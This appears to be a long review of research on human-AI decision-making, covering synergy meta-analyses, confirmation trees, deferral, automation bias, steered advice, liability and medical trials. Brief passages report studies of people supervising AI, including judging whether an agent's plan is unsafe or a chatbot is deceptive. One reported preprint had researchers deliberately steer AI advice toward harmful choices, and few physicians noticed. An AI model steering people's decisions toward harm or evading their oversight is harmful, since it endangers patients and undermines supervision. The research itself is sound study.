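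In the original meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to synergy. The bottom row suggests that this average may combine losses in some studies with gains in others. An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing, but someone who gets feedback on the right answers may learn which explanations accompany mistakes. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

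The evidence for this is limited. Both intervals for feedback include zero, and the figure for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have used tasks better suited to pairs. Berger and colleagues checked, one at a time, the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the effect did not change. They also examined three studies that had published each participant's successive decisions, and found that people learned to side with the more accurate AI only when the task offered useful clues about its reliability.

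They call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Even if those experiments succeed, many professions could not easily apply the results, because people learn little from late or unreliable feedback. A docter who sends a patient home may wait months to find out whether she was right, or never find out.

Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline raise a more basic objection, which Berger and colleagues report. They argue that many experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer. Suppose participants see a defendant's age and criminal record and an AI's prediction of rearrest, but aren't told how common rearrest is or how often the AI is right. They have no sound way to decide when to override the AI, so their mistakes are weak evidence of bias.

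This objection weakens the claim that people reason badly about advice. The pairs of person and AI in those experiments still did worse than the better of the two alone, but the objection means this loss is a poor guide to what better-informed people could achieve.

### A second person in place of advice

Another response to the disappointing average is to stop showing people the AI's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure that they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

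1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges it separately.
2. If the two agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without the AI's influence, and that judgement decides it.

If a second person decides only the yes-or-no questions on which the first person and the AI disagree, the result is the same as a majority vote among the three, but the second person has fewer cases to judge.

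The researchers used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on subjects that included skin cancer, colonoscopies, faked videos, news headlines and rearrest. For each case, they formed every possible pair of unaided people and worked out what the tree would have decided. They then compared its accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

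The difference comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

| Type of disagreement | Share of all cases | Advised person ends up right | Second person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

Advised people mostly kept their first answers when the AI disagreed. This helped when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right in most of the disagreements. When the AI was right, a second person with no first answer to defend sided with it far more often than the advised people did.

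On these figures, advised people would settle about 17.5 disagreements correctly in every 100 cases, and the tree about 21. Someone who followed the AI in every disagreement would also get 21 right, so the tree's average advantage over advice is not evidence of synergy. In datasets where advised people did worse than the AI, the tree narrowed the gap, and where they did better, it extended their lead.

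The researchers give a formula for the tree's accuracy when all errors are independent. By this formula, the tree beats the AI alone whenever the square of a person's odds of being right is larger than the AI's odds. People who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1, which square to 16 to 1, so with two such people the tree would beat any AI that is less than about 94% accurate. Real errors overlap, which lowers that limit. In the ten datasets, people were right in roughly 70% of all cases, but when the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person was right only 47% of the time. Many of the cases the AI got wrong were evidently hard for people too.

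The tree also needs more labour, because the second person had to step in for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of the gain may come from this extra person, since the study compares two people and an AI with one person and an AI. A comparison with two advised people would show how much of the gain comes from judging independently.

Four of the datasets also included people who saw explanations with the AI's advice, in 16 versions. The tree was more accurate than people given 11 of these versions, about as accurate as those given two, and less accurate than those given three. The three versions that outperformed the tree all came from a hotel-review task in which unaided people were right 51% of the time, so a second person's answer was little better than chance. Among dermatologists, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not increase accuracy, while the tree raised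 it by three percentage points.

### Sending people the AI's doubtful cases

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of deferral at Google DeepMind. The task was to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgments that gave its most common verdict.

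The AI alone was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority verdict of several human raters was right about 80.6%. When the two were combined, the AI decided the sentences on which its confidence was above 62%, and people decided the other 280. People were right about 71.3% of those 280, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, 1.6 points above the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best for these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones. The combination also beat the AI alone at a range of other cut-offs.

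The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was worse at them. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's work. Only a list of search results and quoted evidence, with no reasoning or verdict, significantly raised accuracy. Individual raters were right 73.3% of the time with this help and 69.3% without it. They improved from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict, which they had not seen, was right, and did no worse where it was wrong.

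Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Jain and colleagues conclude that people rely on the AI more appropriately when they see evidence without a verdict.

In a later round, the combination of the AI and evidence-assisted people reached 91.3%. Some of those raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the rise from 89.3%. In a still later round, the combination of the AI and unaided raters reached 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were with no help. Help that works in a single session may therefore become useless or harmful with practice.

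### Tests on a wider range of tasks

Rishub Jain, first author on the DeepMind study, also helped to lead two tests on more varied tasks, and neither found much synergy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, compared members of the public with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, on questions that tested specialist knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deception. On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between them reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, which the study was far too small to distinguish from chance.

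People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have reached about 78% accuracy. The selection rules did not pick out those questions because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On deception, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The rules therefore left between 93% and 99% of all questions to the AI. At DeepMind, selection was worthwhile because the fact-checker's accuracy fell sharply when its confidence was low, while people's accuracy fell much less.

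Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions where its confidence was low. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Nearly all of the reliable improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly. However, the raters were not specialists, and experts might correct more of the AI's mistakes in their own field.

The newer test, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions. Many of the questions were about supervising AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a chatbot was being deceptive. The researchers chose tasks that left the AI room for improvement. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time and the AI's answer 65.3%. Choosing the correct answer whenever the two differed would have been right 78% of the time.

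The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help. For each, they used the selection rule that did best on the test questions, which should bias the results upward. The average result was still 0.3 points below the better single source.

People's answers were also less useful as a check on the AI when they had its help. Unaided people were right on 36.7% of the questions that the AI got wrong, while people who saw three candidate answers from an AI were right on only 20.6%. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it, because people with help did better on the questions that the AI got right. A study that reported only overall accuracy would have missed this loss. The researchers caution that they compared separate groups and cannot be sure that the help caused the difference.

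### An inventory game with synergy

A recent experiment found a clear advantage for people who made the final decision. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants in a classroom played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop. They lost sales if they ordered too little and paid more for storage if they ordered too much. The score was the shop's profit as a share of what it would have earned by meeting all demand with no stock ever left over. The AI was Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash, which was also given the recommendation of a standard inventory formula.

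| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| AI with the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| AI with the formula's advice and occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |
| Person with advice from both the formula and the AI | 0.534 |

People with both kinds of advice scored about 11% higher than the AI alone. Nobody played without advice, so the experiment lacks the usual baseline of an unaided person. But the result would fail to count as synergy only if unaided people scored above 0.534, far better than people scored with the formula's help.

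An average like this could be misleading. If weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it, the group could beat both averages without any player doing better than she or the AI would have done alone. Baek and colleagues compared the spread of scores with and without the AI's advice to calculate the smallest share of players who must have done better than both they and the AI would have done alone. That share was between 30% and 60%, depending on the product. As before, players working "alone" had the formula's advice.

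Players improved on the AI partly by noticing things it missed, such as an order that was never going to arrive, which resembles Meehl's broken-leg case. Unlike in most decision experiments, players could also adjust the AI's figure instead of having to accept or reject it, and they saw the actual demand after every order, a form of outcome feedback. These features may have helped, but the experiment did not vary either one and used only three products, so it cannot show which feature mattered.

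### What laboratory averages cannot show

The meta-analysis covers the tasks that researchers chose to study. Many are short online tasks for paid volunteers, who lose little by making a mistake. It also leaves out any task that the person or the AI cannot attempt alone, where a partnership might be most valuable.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of rare, serious errors. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the meta-analysis, a reviewer of an early draft raised this objection, arguing that people stay involved in high-stakes decisions because of worries about unusual cases, and that in software even an error rate of 0.1% can be crippling. Suppose an AI makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases, three of them disastrous. A person who prevents those three but introduces ten trivial errors lowers accuracy from 97% to 96.3%, and many organisations would accept that exchange.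 In the published paper, Vaccaro and colleagues agree that people may be worth including for this reason and propose scores that weight each error by how serious it is.

Most of the experiments could not have detected a benefit from catching rare, disastrous errors. If one case in 1,000 contains such an error and 100 participants each judge 30 cases, they will encounter about three errors in total.

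People with AI help may not catch those errors. In one task in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people judged whether an AI agent's detailed plan was safe. Unaided people recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, while people who had seen the AI's candidate answers recognised 81.2%. The second group was more accurate on the safe plans, where a mistake would usually matter less.

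## What people do when the advice is wrong

Serious errors by an AI advisor are often too rare to study in an ordinary experiment, so researchers make some of the advice wrong on purpose. They then compare the decisions of people who received the wrong advice with those of people who received correct advice or none. The comparison with correct advice measures the full harm from the AI's error, including the loss of the help it would otherwise have given, while the comparison with no advice shows whether people would have done better on their own.

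People and AIs often make the same mistakes independently, so a study of wrong advice needs a comparison group that doesn't see the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, some doctors saw an AI's diagnostic suggestions during practice consultations and others did not. The wrong suggestions were real AI errors. When doctors saw a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI made a wrong suggestion that the doctor didn't see, the diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). Without the second group, the whole 57% would have looked like over-reliance. The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

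### Missed warnings and false ones

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an early experiment of this kind. Participants performed a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people without it did better at the monitoring task than people with it. Those with the computer made two kinds of error. In omission errors, they missed events because the computer did not flag them. In commission errors, they followed a wrong recommendation even though their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

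An experiment that shows a recommendation in every case can measure only commission errors, but omissions may be the more common danger in medicine. According to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, 76.6% of the severely harmful mistakes in one test of AI models were failures to recommend an important test or treatment. That study examined only the models' advice, so it does not show how many doctors would have noticed the omissions.

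### Physicians with a faulty AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would discover an AI's mistake from their own results. The physicians, recruited online, treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. A supposed AI labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The drug actually had the same effect in both groups.

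In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients who received the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who didn't. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

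| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled barely sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices helped hide the AI's mistake. They gave an effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the other. A physician who compared only the groups' overall recovery rates would have thought the AI was right. To find the error, she had to compare the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups.

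The physicians had no such excuse in the second experiment, because 70% of patients in each group recovered whether or not they were given the drug. The physicians still rated the useless drug at 47 for patients whom the AI had called barely sensitive, so trust in the AI cannot account for the whole error. Vinas and colleagues attribute part of it to an illusion of causality, in which people credit a treatment because they often give it and patients often recover.

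These physicians received outcome feedback after every case, so feedback alone does not ensure that people learn when to distrust an AI. But the study had no group whose labels came from a human colleague. In an earlier version, members of the public made the same mistakes when the researchers did not present the labels as the work of an AI. The physicians may have been trusting an official-looking classification, whatever its source. Their general attitude to AI did not predict how much of the drug they gave, and neither did their opinion of this AI's reliability.

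Physicians can also follow harmful advice about real diseases. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 medRxiv preprint, not yet peer reviewed, in which 225 physicians read written cases about intensive care for brain and nerve conditions, with AI advice attached. When the researchers deliberately steered the advice toward a harmful choice, the physicians made that kind of choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was not steered. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. Accidental errors may be easier to notice than advice designed to mislead, and many would do less harm.

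Wrong advice from AI can still mislead physicians trained in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those who received suggestions containing serious clinical errors had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores than those who received error-free suggestions. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the training made them more resistant to wrong advice.

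In another experiment, physicians overcame much of the bad advice they received. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI that recommends how to support the circulation of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were better overall than what the original doctors had done, but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw the AI's plain recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI.

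These physicians could check the advice against their own knowledge of sepsis, whereas nobody could know anything about the invented disease. The AI was also wrong in about two-thirds of the six decisions, which may have made it easier to distrust. Everyone in the experiment received some form of advice, so it did not measure how well the physicians would have done without any.

Less experienced doctors seem more easily misled. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a mammography study from Cologne in which inexperienced readers were the most likely to accept wrong suggestions. It also cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers gained the most from AI help. A hospital that withheld the AI from its junior doctors to protect them from its errors might therefore lose most of the benefit.

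### Cadets, civilians and algorithm aversion

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds. They gave a first answer, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

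Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier images, because everyone could check the advice on those against a guide. When the AI was wrong, civilians switched to its answer in an estimated 18.2% of trials and cadets in 8.3%. The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference. The estimates adjust for sex, age and scores on practice images, where the cadets did much better. They cannot adjust for the three years between the two surveys, during which AI became far more familiar, or for other ways in which cadets differ from civilians.

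Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was common, occurring in 45.1% of trials for civilians and 44.4% for cadets, while automation bias occurred in only 9.0% and 3.9%. The aversion figures are hard to interpret because they include every case where someone did not switch after correct advice, which Kahn and colleagues acknowledge is not always a sign of distrust. They say they counted only trials where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals, 1,592 civilian and 516 cadet trials, match the number of all easier trials with AI advice. If the count did include all of those trials, many of the people who "rejected" correct advice had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

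Comparing the two sources of advice is a better test of algorithm aversion. Civilians switched in 12.1% of trials after advice from the AI and 11.1% after advice from the analyst. For cadets, the figures were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this experiment provides no evidence that people discounted advice because it came from a machine.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of test with physicians. Human experts wrote all the advice about a set of chest X-rays, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it had the AI label, but inaccurate advice made diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had. This suggests that a low opinion of AI advice does not protect people from its errors, though the study covered only eight cases and its participants were mostly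 less experienced physicians.

Doctors' stated intentions may be an equally poor guide to what they do. In the surveys that *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* reviewed, between 64% and 86% of respondents said that a physician who disagreed with an AI would rely on their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. But the physicians who received steered advice in the preprint rarely disagreed with it.

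### A false nuclear warning

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that put 113 people in a similar position.

Participants faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean attack and decide whether to strike first. Two groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI. After each of the first four crises, everyone learned whether North Korea had attacked. During those four crises, one of the two AI groups saw only reasonable assessments, while the other saw one that put the risk absurdly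 high.

In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike. Among people who had seen only reasonable assessments from the AI, 11 of 35 (31.4%) launched one, compared with 3 of 34 (8.8%) among people with no AI and 4 of 44 (9.1%) among those who had seen it fail. The groups were small, so a few different decisions would have changed the result noticeably.

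The AI assessment used the same 25 indicators that participants could read, so deferring to it meant trusting its interpretation over their own. Tao points out that a credible human analyst might have swayed people just as much, a possibility the experiment did not test. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and they knew that nobody would die because of their survey answers. Real officers might be more careful, but they might also have worked with a reliable system for years, whereas these participants had seen it succeed four times.

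### Why people defer

Several different processes can lead someone to accept wrong advice, and few experiments separate them.

Reduced attention is the most natural explanation for omission errors. If an alarm has always sounded when something was wrong, people have less reason to keep checking the instruments. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. But people can pay attention and still be misled. The physicians who treated the invented disease made 60 decisions and saw the result of each, but they may not have known which results to compare.

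Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer available and adjust it too little. The anchor can be the person's answer or the AI's, depending on which comes first. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* saw the AI's label before they decided anything, which Vinas and colleagues say is also the usual order in practice. The cadets gave their own answer first, as did the radiologists in the knee study, who mostly kept their diagnosis whether the advice was right or wrong. Committing to an answer first protects people from the AI's mistakes partly by making them less likely to accept any advice, including correct advice.

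Time pressure may make people rely more on advice because checking takes time, but the evidence is thin. The aircraft and nuclear experiments both had short time limits, but neither compared people who had more time with people who had less. Tao expects stress and complexity to increase reliance on AI in a real crisis, though he notes that high stakes could make people more vigilant. The effect does not require time pressure, because Vinas and colleagues found it in a task for which they mention no time limit.

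People may also trust a source because they have reason to think it is good. The cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from a source described as extensively tested, and after 4.6% of those from a source described as still in testing. In the experiment, these descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right. The habit could still serve the cadets well in a competent organisation, where extensively tested sources would be more accurate.

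### Fear of blame

A doctor who believes an AI is wrong can still follow it because she expects more legal trouble if she overrules it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on a NEJM AI study that measured this risk with mock jurors. The study simulated two malpractice cases, one in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage, and one in which a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

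In both cases the AI was right and overriding it caused harm, so neither shows how a jury would treat a doctor who followed wrong advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* examines a closer situation. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. Different versions of the story varied whether the AI had recommended the standard dose and whether the physician had accepted the recommendation. As the title indicates, following the AI can reduce a physician's liability.

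If a doctor faces less blame for following an AI than for overruling it, she has a reason to defer that is unrelated to accuracy. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning risks a lawsuit if the patient turns out to be ill, but risks much less by ordering an unnecessary scan. Michael Bernstein, lead author on the mock-jury study, worries that this will lead to more "defensive medicine", meaning extra tests that protect the doctor more than the patient. In his study, fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist if they knew how often the AI was wrong.

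Christopher Myers and two colleagues argue that hospitals expect doctors to use AI to prevent errors, but that doctors are responsible for deciding when to override it (reported in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025). According to Bettelheim, the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

Mock verdicts show that doctors have an incentive to defer to AI, but not how many act on it. Nobody will sue a laboratory participant over a fictitious patient, so fear of blame cannot explain the over-reliance in these experiments. It could add to over-reliance in hospitals, and doctors who defer for that reason would not stop if they paid closer attention or understood AI better.

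### When it is reasonable to follow wrong advice

Following an advisor who is usually right is often the best policy, even though it sometimes leads to mistakes. An experimenter who looks only at the mistakes may call a sensible policy a bias. Whether a person was reasonable to follow the advice depends on how likely it was to be wrong, given everything the person could see.

Let e be the AI's error rate in cases of the kind at hand. Suppose the person has evidence against the advice that is L times as likely to appear when the advice is wrong as when it is right, and that following wrong advice does c times as much harm as rejecting right advice. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the advice is wrong are L × e/(1 − e). The person should then reject the advice if

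e > 1/(1 + cL)

For example, if a doctor is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and her errors are independent of the AI's, she disagrees with it four times as often when it is wrong as when it is right. If she has no other evidence, L is 4. Stronger evidence against the advice, such as a contradictory result from a reliable blood test, might have an L of 50. The table gives the AI error rate above which she should reject the advice.

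| Evidence against the advice | Both mistakes equally harmful | Following wrong advice ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Her own disagreement (L = 4) | 20% | 2.4% |
| A clear contradiction (L = 50) | 2.0% | 0.2% |

If the AI is wrong in 10% of such cases and both mistakes are equally harmful, she should accept its advice when she merely disagrees and reject it when she has the blood test. The objection that deference is rational therefore holds in only some experiments.

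In the 1999 flight task, the automated aid's reliability does not justify the commission errors, in which participants followed a recommendation that the other instruments contradicted. Those instruments were always right, so they were the better guide whenever the two disagreed, even if the aid was rarely wrong. A participant could at most argue that checking them was not worth the effort.

The case of the invented disease is less clear-cut. Suppose that with valid AI labels, 85% of treated patients in one group and 55% in the other would have recovered. The typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients in the first group and 17 in the second, and about 70% recovered in each. Those results are roughly 15 times as likely if the labels are worthless as if they are valid. A physician could reasonably have kept believing the labels only if she began by thinking that fewer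 than about 6% of such AI systems are worthless.

Vinas and colleagues accept that the deference may have been reasonable, since doctors learn to work within established classifications and these doctors did not know whether anyone had tested this one. But they argue that the recovery rates should at least have affected the ratings of the drug. Their argument is strongest for the second experiment, because trusting the AI's labels gave no reason to believe that a useless drug helped "barely sensitive" patients.

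To judge whether to follow an AI's advice, a person needs to know its error rate on similar cases, which can be very different from its overall rate. The sepsis AI improved on doctors' decisions across thousands of patients, so a physician who knew only that might sensibly have followed it. But in the six complex decisions, following it would have been a mistake about two times in three.

A participant in the nuclear experiment could fully accept the AI's estimate of a 67% chance that North Korea was about to attack and still refuse to launch. The estimate left a one-in-three chance that no attack was imminent, and starting a nuclear war by mistake would do great harm.

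### Planted errors and real ones

Experimenters often plant far more errors than a system in use would make. About half of the aircraft recommendations, for example, were wrong. Such high error rates make over-reliance look like a larger share of the problem than it may be in practice. Suppose a person follows half of all wrong advice, in cases she would have gotten right alone, and rejects a tenth of all right advice, in cases she would have gotten wrong alone. If the AI is wrong in half of 1,000 cases, she makes 250 errors by following it and 50 by rejecting it. If it is wrong in only 5% of them, she makes 25 errors by following it and 95 by rejecting it.

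In the preprint, 49.4% of physicians' decisions were harmful when they received the steered advice. If only one piece of advice in 100 were that harmful, and physicians reacted to it in the same way, harmful decisions would rise from 2.0% to about 2.5% of the total, which is still a serious increase in intensive care.

People's reactions to wrong advice probably depend on how often they encounter errors. The review by Lyell and Coiera found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems, and in the nuclear experiment a single visible failure brought launches back to the level of people with no AI. Participants who meet many planted errors may become more suspicious than a doctor whose software has been right all month. A laboratory experiment can therefore overestimate how often wrong advice will do harm while underestimating how readily people will follow it.

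## Randomised trials in medicine

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who gets an AI's help, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The AI usually makes mistakes at its natural rate, unlike in experiments with planted errors, and the result reflects both the benefit and harm of its advice. To test whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone, researchers also need the AI's score working alone on the same cases. This is easy to get with written cases or stored X-rays, but researchers rarely have it in trials with real patients.

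### Physicians with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six complex written cases. All of them could use conventional reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Experts who did not know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each, and the next steps they proposed.

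*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports a median score of 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, an estimated 16 points above the physicians without it (confidence interval 2 to 30), so its advantage could have been small or very large. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with GPT-4 averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it 565, a difference that could be due to chance.

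GPT-4 alone did much better than the physicians who used it. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those ideas. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

In a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage the patients in five written cases. Such questions have no clear right answers, so a panel of experts agreed on a scoring guide. Physicians with GPT-4 scored about 6 points higher than those with conventional resources only. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the physicians with GPT-4 also took longer and did not outperform GPT-4 alone. The result may not conflict with that of the diagnostic trial, whose confidence interval includes a gain of 6 points.

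### Who gives an opinion first

In the diagnostic trial, physicians could consult GPT-4 however they liked. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial of a more structured approach, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on a diagnosis. The AI gave the first opinion in one workflow and the second opinion in the other. *AI Consilium* reports that both workflows led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but that physicians working with the AI again had no clear advantage over the AI alone. The comparison with conventional resources does not show how much the special instructions improved on an ordinary chatbot.

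Whether people see an AI's advice before or after forming their own view can affect which mistakes they make. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), some radiologists saw an AI's findings together with the X-ray, while others saw them only after making a provisional decision. The first group agreed with the AI more. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but agreeing with it improved their diagnoses only slightly, because they also followed its errors. Like the radiologists in the knee study, the second group rarely changed their minds when the AI disagreed.

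Comparisons of this kind need similar people in each group. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also examined both orders, but the physicians who diagnosed first were junior specialists, while those who used the AI throughout were residents, who are still in training. Any difference between the groups could come from their experience rather than the order in which they diagnosed and used the AI.

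### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache on a night out. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that had led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

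The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Names a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Names one while chatting with a user | Picks the right action, given the full scenario |
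|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using a chatbot were worse at naming relevant conditions than people without one. With each model, fewer than 34.5% of users' responses included a relevant condition, and people without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming one (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If the rate among chatbot users were a third, the rate in the other group would be about 47%. Chatbots made no significant difference to the choice of action, which was right in about 43% of all responses, compared with 20% for random guessing.

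Much of the loss occurred before the model made any suggestion. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only about 69% of chats with users. In 16 of the 30 chats that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

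The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another chat, a model focused on a passing mention of Saudi Arabia that had little to do with the problem.

An even larger loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. At most about half of the users who saw one listed it in their final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

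The models' scores on their own are a hard baseline to match because doctors wrote the scenarios and chose which details to include. A person at home has no such summary to paste into a chatbot, so they could not use the AI in this way. The participants had the scenario in front of them, though, while real patients must also notice and describe their own symptoms. Real patients might try harder, but they might also be frightened or in pain.

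Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The researchers selected 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right action in 57.3% of chats and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, much better than the real people did. The simulated patients' scores on each scenario weakly predicted how often people chose the right action and did not predict how often people named a relevant condition.

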